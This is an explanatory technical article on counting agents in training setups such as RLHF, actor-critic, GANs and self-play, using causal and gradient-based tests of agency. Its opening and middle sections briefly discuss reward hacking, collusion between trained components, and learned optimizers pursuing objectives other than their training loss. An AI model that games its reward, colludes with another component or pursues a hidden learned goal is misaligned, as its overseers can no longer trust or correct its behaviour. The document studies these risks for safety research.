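# Counting the agents inside a training setup: policies, reward models, critics, discriminators and opponents

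## The parts of a training setup and what each one optimizes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgements of its answers. An RLHF run usually keeps several neural networks in memory at once: one writes answers, another scores them, and often a third predicts the score. Each has its own objective, which raises the question of how many agents the run contains. Researchers have defined agency in ways that imply one, two or none.

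The count matters for AI safety because the parts can interact badly. The network in training can raise its score without doing what its designers want, which researchers call exploitation or reward hacking. Two components can collude, both improving their scores through joint behaviour that defeats the purpose of having two. The updates can also cycle or diverge instead of settling.

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A loss is a formula that turns the network's output into a single number, where lower is better. The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss rises or falls as each parameter changes. A gradient step moves all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and a training run repeats this step many thousands of times. An optimizer is any process that adjusts parameters this way to improve a stated objective.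 The policy is the network that acts or writes, and its judge is whatever component supplies the score that trains it.

### RLHF

The standard example is OpenAI's InstructGPT, the subject of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts, and first fine-tuned GPT-3 on those answers. For each prompt in a second set of 33,000, the contractors ranked four to nine of the model's answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer.

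OpenAI then fitted a reward model to these pairs. This network takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, r. Its loss on a pair is

−log σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) )

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The difference in r stands for the log odds that a person would choose the first answer. A difference of 0 predicts even odds and costs 0.69; a difference of 2 in the right direction predicts 88% and costs 0.13. The policy's own score appears nowhere in this loss. The result is a rough stand-in for human judgement. Reward models trained on some of the contractors picked the answer that the remaining contractors preferred 69.6% of the time, while the contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

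Only now does reinforcement learning start. For each of 31,000 further prompts, the policy writes an answer and the reward model scores it. An algorithm named PPO (proximal policy optimization) then takes gradient steps that make high-scoring answers more probable. The reward model's parameters stay fixed meanwhile, so it is a frozen judge. The quantity that PPO raises, for a prompt x and an answer y, is

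r(x, y) − β · log( probability of y under the policy / probability of y under the reference copy )

The reference copy is the model as it stood before reinforcement learning, also frozen. The log ratio averaged over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another and is zero when the two are identical. If the policy has become four times as likely as the reference copy to give an answer, the log ratio is 1.39. With β at 0.05, the usual setting in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), that answer loses about 0.07 points of reward. OpenAI added the penalty to limit over-optimization of the reward model. The final InstructGPT models had another term that rewarded the policy for still predicting ordinary pretraining text well, so the policy's own objective was a sum of different kinds of terms.

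A judge that learns during the same run as the policy is co-trained. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players with three processes running at the same time. The policy acted, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updated it to increase its predicted reward. People compared pairs of clips of its behavior, each one or two seconds long. Supervised learning repeatedly refit the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far, so the predicted reward for the same behavior could change while the policy was learning to increase it.

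### Actor and critic

InstructGPT's run also contained a critic, a network that predicts how much reward is still to come. A language model's answer receives its score only when it is complete, and the critic helps to assign credit to individual tokens (words or pieces of words). In the loop described in Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the policy writes an answer and receives its reward. At each token, the training program subtracts the critic's prediction from the reward that followed to get the advantage. Training makes a token more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The critic's own loss is the squared error of its predictions. OpenAI started InstructGPT's critic as a copy of the reward model, so the two networks began the run with the same learned parameters, but the run updated only the critic's.

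PPO has one loss for the policy and another for the critic. The policy's loss includes the advantage, which is computed from the critic's predictions. If the gradient of the policy's loss flowed back through the advantage, it would change those predictions to lower the policy's loss, even if that made them less accurate. Programmers therefore stop the gradient at the advantage by treating it as a constant, so the policy's loss doesn't update the critic through it.

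Outside language models, the critic often has a larger role. Pfau and Vinyals (2016), in *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods*, distinguish two uses. When the critic serves as a baseline for the advantage, even a poor one leaves the policy's average update correct. In other methods the policy (the actor) learns by increasing the critic's estimate, so errors in the critic become errors in what the policy learns.

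Some setups have no critic. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), popular for training on reasoning tasks, samples several answers to one prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. According to Lambert, this avoids keeping a whole extra copy of the model in memory. GRPO also trains only one network, where PPO trains two for much the same job. Many reasoning runs also omit the KL penalty.

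### Generator and discriminator

A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to produce samples, typically images, that resemble a set of real examples. Its policy goes by the name of generator and turns random noise into a sample. Its judge is a discriminator, which estimates the probability D that a sample is real. In Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues' *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014), both networks train on one quantity:

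V = average of log D(real sample) + average of log( 1 − D(generated sample) )

In each round, the program draws a batch of generated samples and a batch of real ones, and takes a gradient step on the discriminator that raises V. It then draws fresh noise and takes a gradient step on the generator that lowers V. The gradient for this second step passes through the discriminator, but the step updates only the generator's parameters. With unlimited capacity, the process ends when generated samples follow the same distribution as real ones and D is one half everywhere.

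This is a zero-sum game, since one network's gain is exactly the other's loss. In practice, the generator learns too slowly on that objective when the discriminator confidently rejects its samples, so practitioners usually train it to increase log D(generated sample) instead. The two losses still conflict but no longer sum to zero. Goodfellow's later *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) adds that one can equally regard the discriminator as a teacher, since the generator uses its estimates to improve.

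A GAN's generator and discriminator are arranged much like an actor and a critic. One network produces outputs, and the other, with access to outside information, evaluates them. Pfau and Vinyals make the comparison exact by imagining an environment that randomly shows either a real image or the actor's, and gives a reward of 1 for the real one. The actor's images cannot affect that reward. The critic learns which features predict reward, the actor adopts them, and the critic then lowers its estimate of their value. An ordinary actor can earn more real reward by improving, so its critic has no such reason to lower its estimates. On this account, the opposition in a GAN comes from the environment rather than from the two-network design.

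### Self-play

In self-play, a policy trains against an opponent that is often a copy of itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes DeepMind's AlphaZero, whose single network outputs a probability for each move and a prediction of the result. A tree search guided by these outputs picks the moves for both sides. A finished game scores −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. Gradient steps then bring the predicted result closer to the actual one and the move probabilities closer to those from the search, and the updated network plays the next games.

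AlphaZero thus has something like an actor and a critic, but it trains them on one summed loss. Two networks that share a loss behave like one larger network, because a small enough gradient step on either part lowers the same loss, and training can settle at a minimum. With separate losses, a step that lowers one network's loss may raise the other's. Goodfellow's tutorial calls this a game, because each player's loss depends on parameters it does not control. The resting point of a game is a Nash equilibrium, where neither network can lower its own loss by changing only its own parameters. Adding two losses together in code does not by itself make them shared. PPO programs often add them, but if the networks are separate and the gradient is stopped between them, each network is still trained only on its own term.

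The scoring of the game makes AlphaZero's players compete, but a single loss updates the parameters. Its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, generated games with the best earlier version of the network and replaced it only when a newer version beat it by a margin of 55%. This difference matters because engineers often treat other players as part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that this is correct when opponents are frozen but wrong when all the players are learning at once.

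Self-play for language models usually has no board and no winner. A proposer sets tasks and a solver attempts them. *CompassPlay* (2026) gives a clear account of the loop:

1. The proposer writes a task, starting from past tasks or from a theorem already proved.
2. The solver makes several attempts at it.
3. A verifier, such as a Python executor or the proof checker Lean 4, marks each attempt right or wrong. It is a fixed program and learns nothing.
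4. The solver's reward is the mark. The proposer's reward is commonly 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts that succeeded, provided that s is neither 0 nor 1.

The proposer receives a difficulty reward of 0.75 if two of the solver's eight attempts succeed, but none if all eight fail. It therefore gains when the solver fails more often, unless the solver fails every time. *CompassPlay* instead rewards the proposer for tasks whose gradient points in the same direction as the gradient on a reference set of target problems. This brings the proposer's objective closer to what the designers want from the solver.

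The proposer and solver may be two networks or one. *Absolute Zero* (2025) uses a single language model for both roles, and *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes this training as a joint update on rewards for task quality and solution accuracy. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), which also shares the weights, presents the roles as reinforcing each other, with practice at writing valid problems improving solving and practice at solving improving problem writing. Sharing weights makes it harder to tell which part is learning. In *CompassPlay*'s coding experiments, the proposals kept changing even with the proposer's reward switched off, because the solver's updates altered the same weights. In its theorem-proving experiments, which used two separate networks, the proposer was frozen.

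| Component | Its objective | Data it receives | Does it learn during the run? | Relation to the policy's objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy (actor, generator, solver) | A high score from its judge, minus any KL penalty | Prompts, game positions, noise or tasks | Yes | The same |
| Reward model | Predict which answer people prefer | Human comparisons | No in InstructGPT; yes in the 2017 robot and Atari runs | Differs |
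| Reference copy | None | The policy's answers | No | None; it anchors the KL penalty |
| Critic | Predict future reward | The policy's actions and the rewards that follow | Yes | Differs |
| AlphaZero's result prediction | Predict who wins | Positions and results from self-play | Yes | Matches, in that both share one loss |
| Discriminator | Tell real samples from generated ones | Both kinds of sample | Yes | Opposes |
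| Verifier | None | Tasks and attempts | No | None; its mark is the solver's reward |
| Board-game opponent | Win the game | The same positions, from the other side | Yes if it is the current network, no if it is an older copy | Opposes |
| Proposer | Tasks that the solver solves seldom but not never | Past tasks or a seed theorem | Usually | Partly opposes under the difficulty reward |

### Training process, trained network, learned optimizer

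The table lists what training pushes each network toward, not what the network does internally once trained. The word "optimizer" makes the two easy to confuse. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) supplies the usual terms. The base optimizer is the training process, typically gradient descent on some loss. It produces a trained network, called the learned algorithm, which may be no more than a collection of rules of thumb. If that network searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it, it is a learned optimizer, or mesa-optimizer.

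*Risks from Learned Optimization* defines an optimizer by its internal structure. A bottle cap keeps water in very well, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. The term "mesa-optimizer" describes a whole network by the kind of algorithm it has learned to run, not a small agent inside the network. AlphaZero's tree search would not qualify, since engineers wrote it by hand.

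A learned optimizer's objective can differ from the one in the loss. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a network rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. Training could produce a network that seeks doors or one that seeks red things, and the two would act alike in those mazes but would act differently if the doors were blue. Once training ends, the loss no longer affects what the network does. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger stressed that behaviour on the training data cannot show which objective a network has learned, or whether it searches or runs on heuristics. In an RLHF run, PPO is certainly an optimizer, but whether the finished chat model, the reward model or the critic is a learned optimizer depends on its internals.

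### Four candidate answers

For the RLHF run with a policy, a critic and a frozen reward model, the candidate counts are these:

- Only the policy is an agent, which is how Christiano and colleagues use the word, and everything else belongs to its surroundings.
- Every component with a separately trained objective is an agent, as in the two-agent model of an actor and critic in Kenton, Kumar and colleagues' *Discovering Agents* (2022), which gives two here, or three if the reward model's earlier training counts.
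- The whole setup is one agent, a reading that Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) work out in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* for an actor and critic that together act so as to maximize a reward neither has as its own objective.
- A finished, frozen network is in general no agent at all, because Kenton and colleagues reserve the word for systems that would change their behaviour if their actions had different effects and they could learn of it.

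## Causal tests for how many agents a setup contains

Work that defines agency through cause and effect has variously counted an actor and a critic as two agents, one agent or none. Kenton and colleagues' test for agency is whether a system would behave differently if it learned that its actions had different effects. A firm would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, but a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Both may suit their situation perfectly, so they can't be told apart just by watching them. The definition therefore calls for an experiment in which someone changes what the system's actions do, gives it a chance to learn of the change, and checks whether it behaves differently.

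### From experiments to a count

The running example in *Discovering Agents* is a mouse on a strip of three squares. It starts in the middle and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on its chosen side with probability 0.75 and on the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Choosing right therefore gets the mouse the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and choosing left 30%.

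The mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese are object-level variables, which take new values on every trial. Each variable has a mechanism that determines its value: the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice and the odds on where the cheese lies. If the ice became so slippery that the mouse landed on the wrong side 75% of the time, going left would be the better choice, and a mouse that had learned this would switch. The mouse's mechanism thus depends on the ice's. Causal models commonly assume that mechanisms don't depend on one another, but Kenton and colleagues identify agents by a particular kind of dependence between them.

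The mouse can adapt only if it can learn of the change. It has no way to do this when an experimenter alters the ice for a single trial after it has finished learning. If the experimenter alters the ice for every trial, the mouse can adapt, and its new rule becomes visible once its behaviour has settled.

The full procedure runs as follows:

1. Take each pair of variables, mechanisms included. Hold everything else fixed, change one of the pair and record whether the other responds. Draw an arrow for each response.
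2. Among the arrows between mechanisms, mark the terminal ones. An arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is terminal if V's mechanism still responds once W has no further effects, and stops responding once V has none.
3. Label a variable a decision if its mechanism receives a terminal arrow, and a utility if its mechanism sends one.
4. Assign decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal arrows link them, directly or through other variables. The number of separate groups is the number of agents.

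Terminal arrows distinguish a goal from a means to it. The mouse adapts to the cheese's location even though nothing further depends on the cheese, so that arrow is terminal. The mouse would stop adapting to the ice if its position did not affect whether it got the cheese, so the arrow from the ice is not terminal.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions:

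- Each linked group of decisions and utilities belongs to a single agent and contains at least one of each.
- Every agent chooses optimally in every situation, whatever the experimenter does to the mechanisms.
- An agent that faces a tie always breaks it the same way.
- Only decisions have mechanisms that receive terminal arrows.
- The experimenter can set any mechanism to any deterministic rule.

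Neural networks in training satisfy the second assumption only roughly, since gradient steps move toward better choices but may not reach the best one. The first assumption excludes agents that share a utility. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this problem with an assistance game, in which a person and a robot have the same utility but only the person observes the preferences behind it. The procedure assigns every decision to one agent, which they consider a mistake.

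Kenton and colleagues work through all their examples on paper. In the comments on their forum post, co-author Tom Everitt wrote that the work's main value was conceptual clarification, and that it was almost irrelevant whether practical algorithms for causal inference existed. For now, the procedure is mostly a way to check a diagram that somebody has already drawn.

### The actor and critic as two agents

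Suppose an actor can press a red button, which gives a reward of 1, or a blue button, which gives 0. The critic estimates the reward for each button. In Kenton and colleagues' model, the actor's utility is the critic's estimate for the button it presses, and the critic's utility is −(reward − estimate)², which is highest when the estimate equals the reward. Suppose also that the actor tries both buttons often enough in training for the critic to learn both values. The experimenter now swaps the rewards of the two buttons.

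| Stage | Payoffs (red, blue) | Critic's estimates (red, blue) | Actor presses | Actor's utility | Reward | Critic's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Red | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Payoffs swapped, critic frozen | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | Red | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Critic relearns | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | Blue | 1 | 1 | 0 |

While the critic is frozen, the actor keeps pressing a button that gives no reward, and the actor's utility is still 1. The actor changes only after the critic does. The rewards therefore have a direct arrow to the critic's mechanism but not to the actor's.

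To change the actor's choice while the critic stays fixed, the experimenter has to change the actor's own utility. If that utility became the negative of the critic's estimate, the actor would press blue in the first row. The arrow from the actor's utility to the actor is terminal, and so is the arrow from the critic's accuracy score to the critic. No terminal arrow links the actor and its utility to the critic and its score, so the procedure identifies two agents.

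The result settled a puzzle about incentives in actor-critic systems. Researchers use these diagrams to predict what a system will try to control. The rule for a diagram with one agent is that the agent has an incentive to control the variables on causal paths from its decision to its utility. In 2019 Paul Christiano questioned the method in private correspondence, using an apparently reasonable diagram of an actor-critic system in which only the critic was an agent. Neither the state of the world nor the reward lay on a path from the critic's decision to its utility, so the rule implied that the system had no incentive to influence either, even though people build such systems to raise the reward.

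Kenton and colleagues attribute the error to the diagram, which treats the actor as part of the environment. Their procedure would have labelled the actor's choice a decision. This correction prevents the wrong conclusion but doesn't establish the right one, because the rule about paths applies only to diagrams with one agent. They write that a replacement rule would have to capture the joint influence of the actor and critic, and they leave it to future work.

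### The same pair as one agent

They also drew a coarser diagram with only the action, the state and the reward. In this diagram, a single agent maximizes reward and has the expected incentive to control the state. They called the diagram accurate but gave no argument for leaving out the critic. Jørgensen and colleagues provide that argument using causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model can stand in for a detailed one.

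An abstraction translates both outcomes and interventions from a detailed model to a simple one. If an intervention on the detailed model has a translation, one can either carry it out in the detailed model and translate the outcome, or translate the intervention and carry it out in the simple model. The abstraction is valid if both routes give the same distribution of outcomes for every such intervention. It is strong if, in addition, every intervention on the simple model corresponds to at least one on the detailed model.

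Proposition 17 of *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* establishes this for a one-step actor and critic with two actions and two states. Action 0 leads to state 1 with probability s₀, and action 1 leads there with probability s₁. State 0 pays a reward of 1 with probability r₀, and state 1 with probability r₁. An accurate critic gives these estimates:

action 0: r₀(1 − s₀) + r₁s₀

action 1: r₀(1 − s₁) + r₁s₁

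The actor takes the action with the higher estimate. In the simple model, a single agent takes the action with the higher expected reward, computed with the same two formulas. With r₀ = 0.2, r₁ = 0.9, s₀ = 0.3 and s₁ = 0.8, the values are 0.41 for action 0 and 0.76 for action 1, so both models choose action 1. Swapping s₀ and s₁ makes both choose action 0. The models agree for every setting of the four numbers, so the actor and critic together are also an agent whose utility is the reward.

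The proof translates interventions on the action, the state and the reward, but not on the critic, because the one-agent model doesn't contain a critic. That model therefore doesn't cover the middle row of the button table, which has new payoffs and an old critic. It does predict the pair's behaviour whenever the critic has caught up, and where both models apply, its predictions match those of the two-agent model. An engineer who wants to know whether a system will try to influence its surroundings can use the one-agent model, but one who suspects a stale or faulty critic needs the two-agent model.

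How closely a group resembles a single agent can depend on how it makes decisions. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries whose 1,000 citizens voted on pollution levels, then changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the outcome by treating each country as one agent. When each country adopted its median voter's choice, treating it as one agent cut the prediction error by 88.6% compared with assuming that nothing had changed. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, it raised the error by 9.3%. The citizens' utilities are simple formulas chosen for convenience, so the simulation demonstrates the method but isn't evidence about real countries.

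Two agents that share a goal can't always be modeled as one. In another of their examples, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and each receives a payoff of 2 if both choose 1, a payoff of 1 if both choose 0, and nothing if they differ. If both are at 0, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick 1 for both. The one-agent model is therefore not a valid abstraction, because it misses an outcome that the pair can reach. It becomes valid if each agent chooses expecting the other to adapt.

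Either method can therefore give the higher count. Kenton and colleagues' procedure counts the actor and critic as two agents, while abstraction also allows them to be treated as one. The procedure counts two agents with a shared payoff as one, but abstraction does not allow them to be merged, at least when each only responds to what the other is already doing.

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove (Proposition 16) that a variable in a strong abstraction can't be a non-trivial agent if every component it summarises has an independent mechanism, meaning one that stays the same whatever happens to the others. The result also requires the translation to keep distinct inputs distinct. Put loosely, adaptation can't emerge from grouping parts that don't adapt. The proposition can't rule out an agent if even one of the parts is learning, which limits its use on a training run. Jørgensen and colleagues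 present it as a first example of a theorem that rules out agents, and suggest that later ones could help show that two AI systems in a debate are not colluding.

An old objection is that any behaviour is optimal for a constant utility, one that gives every outcome the same value, so a brick is a perfectly rational agent that is indifferent to everything. Jørgensen and colleagues accept this, but call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two situations, which the brick's does not. A component that changed erratically would still pass with a constant utility, so we learn little from a claim of agency until someone also names the utility. Kenton and colleagues' procedure is stricter here, since it requires the behaviour to change because of a downstream effect.

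### Where the count depends on the modeller

An existing thermostat would not adapt if its heater began to cool the room, so on its own it fails the test. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do this, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. Kenton and colleagues treat frozen policies the same way, locating the agency in the training process instead. They regard this as an insight, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. However, two people can count different numbers of agents in the same policy, depending on whether they include its training.

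In the forum discussion, Everitt suggested reserving a separate term, "proper agents", for systems that adapt without going back through the process that made them. Humans, for example, can adjust to a new environment without evolving again. The distinction matters for language models because their behaviour depends on what they read even when their parameters are fixed. If a frozen chat model read in its prompt that a tool now worked differently and changed its plan, it would have adapted by itself, so the general conclusion about frozen policies would not apply to it.

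In the same comments, Ryan Carey, a co-author of earlier work on incentive diagrams, raised the more basic difficulty that the test can be applied only after someone has sorted the variables into object-level ones and mechanisms. For a physical system, that means deciding what counts as a policy, and whether the things that shape it count as representations of the action's effects. Carey asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. He doubted that such questions have right answers, and thought the definition showed how hard it is to identify agents more than how to do it.

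Everitt replied that the division arises naturally when a situation repeats. An appendix to *Discovering Agents* shows this for a program that repeatedly chooses among slot machines. Its policy in round two depends on which machine it chose in round one and what that machine paid. If one leaves out the individual results of round one and merges each mechanism across rounds, an arrow remains from the machines' payout odds to the policy. Training runs also repeat in this way. Their parameters carry over from one batch to the next but their outputs don't, so Carey's problem is less severe for training runs than for ants.

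The number of agents found can still depend on how the modeller represents the system. *Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective* (Ånestrand, 2024), a master's thesis that Everitt helped supervise, considers a system with two learners. If the modeller treats one learner's policy as an ordinary variable, the analysis may find that only the other settles, and so count one agent instead of two. Ånestrand also models a textbook actor-critic algorithm over time. The actor's choices raise the temporal-difference error, which is the gap between the outcome and the critic's prediction, while the critic's estimates bring it closer to zero. Ånestrand draws this as a single utility in both agents' colours. Step 4 of Kenton and colleagues' procedure would merge the actor and critic on that diagram, although they split an algorithm from the same family into two agents.

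Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on which variables the model includes. Their example has three variables: a thermometer's blueprint, the thermometer built from it and the correctness of its readings. With all three in the model, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is the utility. If the blueprint is left out, the thermometer becomes the decision, and if correctness is left out, the thermometer becomes the utility. In the comments, Kenton said he expected that a model with coarser variables would still show some agency but might not preserve the exact number of agents, though he had no results on this.

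Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, generalize the point. They argue that calling anything an agent requires first deciding four things: where its boundary lies, which variables determine whether it causes its own actions, what counts as pursuing a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this would make agency depend on the observer's perspective rather than being an objective feature of a system. It proposes classifying systems by how they process information instead, and holds that agency arises only in the highest of three classes.

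The objection has less force for training setups than it seems to. If someone swaps the payoffs and freezes the critic, the effect on the actor is the same whatever frame we choose. The frame determines which of these experiments a model can represent, and therefore how many agents the model contains.

### Counts for RLHF, GANs and self-play

Neither *Discovering Agents* nor *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* counts the agents in RLHF, a GAN or self-play. The counts below apply their definitions to those setups, with training as part of the system, and are not published results. The last column extends Proposition 17 by analogy.

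| Setup | What adapts during the run | Agents by the procedure | Is there also a one-agent description? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, frozen reward model, no critic | Policy | 1 | It is already one |
| RLHF, frozen reward model, critic | Policy and critic | 2 | Yes, with the reward model's score as its utility |
| RLHF, co-trained reward model, critic | Policy, reward model and critic | 3 | Yes, with human approval as its utility, while the reward model keeps up |
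| GAN | Generator and discriminator | 2, or 1 if the diagram has a single utility | Only if training settles |
| Self-play against a frozen older copy | Current network | 1 | It is already one |
| Self-play with shared weights | One network in both roles | Undefined | Only with a utility that says little about play |

InstructGPT's reward model had fixed parameters during reinforcement learning, and the policy's updates depended on people only through those parameters. If the contractors who ranked InstructGPT's answers had changed their minds about what makes a good answer after reinforcement learning began, the run would not have changed. A frozen reward model is therefore part of the environment.

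The critic in such a run still counts as a second agent, but the policy depends on it less than the actor in the button example depends on its critic. Suppose the payoffs swap while the critic, used only as a baseline, still predicts a reward of 1. Pressing red now has an advantage of 0 − 1 = −1, and pressing blue has 1 − 1 = 0. Training makes red less likely even though the critic hasn't changed. The policy responds to the reward directly, so Christiano's puzzle doesn't arise.

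Including the reward model's earlier training in the analysis adds one more agent. If the preferred and rejected labels had been swapped, the reward model would have learned the opposite scores because its scores affect its loss, and this is enough to pass the causal test. By the same reasoning, a network that learns to forecast rain from past weather is an agent whose utility is its accuracy. The causal definition of an agent is therefore easy to meet, and a high count is not by itself a sign of danger.

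**Co-trained reward model.** When the program keeps refitting the reward model to new comparisons, a change in people's judgement changes first the reward model and then the policy, just as the swapped payoffs reached the actor in two stages. If the reward model is frozen, the change can't reach the policy this way. Kenton and colleagues analyse a similar case, a recommender system that maximizes the clicks predicted by a model of its user. If the user model comes from past click data, a change in how people react to recommendations changes the predicted clicks, and then the recommendations. The system therefore adapts to its own influence on people, which on this definition is the sign that the influence is directed at a goal. This counts against an earlier analysis, which called the design safe on the grounds that the system had no incentive to change the user's opinions.

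The same could happen in RLHF if a policy's answers shift what people approve of and the reward model then learns from their new judgements. The diagram's arrows show this, but the number of agents doesn't, since a third agent could equally be a harmless forecaster. Kenton and colleagues conclude that one can trust incentive diagrams only if only decisions have mechanisms that depend on other mechanisms. This condition fails when the modeller draws the reward model as part of the environment while the program keeps retraining it.

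A GAN can be tested by replacing the photographs of cats in its training data with photographs of dogs. If the discriminator stays frozen, it still gives high scores to cats, and training gives the generator no signal to stop producing them. Once the discriminator learns from the new data, the generator learns to produce dogs. This is the same pattern as with the actor and critic, and the natural count is again two.

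In the original zero-sum GAN, both networks train on one quantity, V, which the discriminator raises and the generator lowers. If the diagram has a single node for V, terminal arrows link it to both networks, and the procedure returns one agent containing two networks trained in opposite directions. Separate nodes for V and −V give two agents, but the method requires logically independent variables, and changing either node necessarily changes the other. Jørgensen and colleagues discuss this problem using an example in which one agent wants more bicycles and another wants fewer. They avoid it by treating a utility as a function of the variables rather than as a variable itself. Under that approach, a GAN has two agents with opposed utilities over the same quantity.

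The proof behind the procedure doesn't cover a GAN. At the theoretical equilibrium, the discriminator gives every image a probability of one half, so all images earn the generator the same score. If the generator always broke this tie the same way, as the third assumption requires, it would produce the same images whatever the real data were, and the discriminator could soon tell them from real ones. Both methods also describe training after it has settled. Jørgensen and colleagues note that learners updating simultaneously can cycle, which models of this kind don't represent.

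In self-play with shared weights, one set of parameters chooses the moves for both sides, so the experimenter can't change one player's rule while holding the other's fixed, as the first step of the procedure requires. Kenton and colleagues' definitions give every variable its own mechanism, so the setup isn't a valid input and the number of agents is undefined.

*On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) provides a formal tool for shared rules, though it was developed for a different problem. It lets one mechanism govern several decisions, each an independent draw from the same rule. Its example is a driver who can't remember whether he has already passed a junction. His payoff is 0 if he takes the first exit, 4 if he takes the second, and 1 if he drives past both. If he could tell the junctions apart, he would get 4. Because he can't,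 he has to use the same probability p of driving on at each. His expected payoff is then 4p(1 − p) + p², which has a maximum of 4/3 at p = 2/3. Fox and colleagues prove that a game with rules shared in this way can have no Nash equilibrium unless players may randomise over whole plans in advance. This can happen even in a zero-sum game with two players and two options at each decision. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) represents the same situation with one decision, the choice of rule, and several chance events that carry it out.

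Either notation can represent a network that plays itself, though both were built for a single forgetful player. Ånestrand likewise considers drawing a learner at successive time steps as two agents with one decision rule, but rejects this as unnatural because the system essentially contains one agent. Applying the one-agent reading to self-play in chess is a problem because the game is zero-sum. An agent credited with both sides' scores would total 0 however it played, so its utility would again be constant and every move would be optimal. Two agents that each want to win would be expected to play well.

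Much the same holds for a language model that acts as both proposer and solver under the difficulty reward. If a share s of the attempts at a task succeed, the solver earns s on average and the proposer earns 1 − s, for a total of 1, unless every attempt fails, in which case both earn 0. With the roles weighted equally, a single agent that maximized the sum would avoid impossible tasks, but it would have no preference among the others and no reason to get better at solving them.

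Training doesn't maximize that sum. The program reinforces each role's outputs according to that role's own reward and applies all the updates to the same parameters. Finding out whether such an update is still a step toward some single objective requires examining the gradients, but not separating the players first.

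## Gradient dynamics of competing losses, and what GANs show

A second test for whether several learning components act as one optimizer uses only their updates. At each setting of all the parameters, every component has a gradient for its own parameters. Together, these gradients give a direction of movement at each setting, which defines a vector field. If this field is the gradient of a single function, the components jointly descend that function and act as one optimizer. Otherwise, they are playing a game. The test doesn't require sorting variables into decisions and utilities first, and it works even on players that share weights, for which the causal procedure gives no answer.

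### The gradient-field test

Suppose one component controls a number x and another controls y. The Jacobian is a table of how fast each component's gradient changes as each parameter changes. Two of its entries are cross-effects, which measure how much y changes the gradient for x and how much x changes the gradient for y. When both components descend the same function f, these entries are equal because both are the same mixed second derivative of f, so the Jacobian is symmetric. Conversely, if the losses are smooth and the Jacobian is symmetric everywhere, there is a single function that both components descend.

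Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018), in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, split any Jacobian J into a symmetric part S and an antisymmetric part A:

S = ½(J + Jᵀ)

A = ½(J − Jᵀ)

where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. If A is zero everywhere, the players are in a potential game, and gradient descent by all of them at once is gradient descent on one function. If S is zero everywhere, they are in a Hamiltonian game, which takes its name from the physics of frictionless motion. Such a game conserves the length of the combined gradient much as a frictionless pendulum conserves energy, so the players can go round an equilibrium indefinitely without getting closer to it.

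Three games with one parameter per player illustrate the test:

| Loss for x | Loss for y | Rows of the Jacobian | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| xy | xy | (0, 1) and (1, 0) | Symmetric: both descend xy |
| xy | −xy | (0, 1) and (−1, 0) | Antisymmetric: a game |
| x² + y² | −(x² + y²) | (2, 0) and (0, −2) | Symmetric: both descend x² − y² |

The last game, from Balduzzi and colleagues, has losses that sum to zero, yet it passes the test for a single optimizer because neither player's gradient depends on the other's parameter. Two unrelated networks trained separately would also pass, because both descend the sum of their losses. Passing the test therefore means that the updates don't conflict, but not that the components work together.

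Unequal learning rates can make a single optimizer fail the symmetry test. Suppose both components descend x² + xy + y², but y learns four times as fast as x. The Jacobian of their updates has rows (2, 1) and (4, 8), so it is not symmetric, even though small enough steps still lower the one function. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019), the extended version of the work, gives the more general condition from game theory, which allows each player a positive weight. Dividing y's row by 4 restores the symmetry here. No positive weights can do this for the game with losses xy and −xy, because the off-diagonal entries of its Jacobian have opposite signs.

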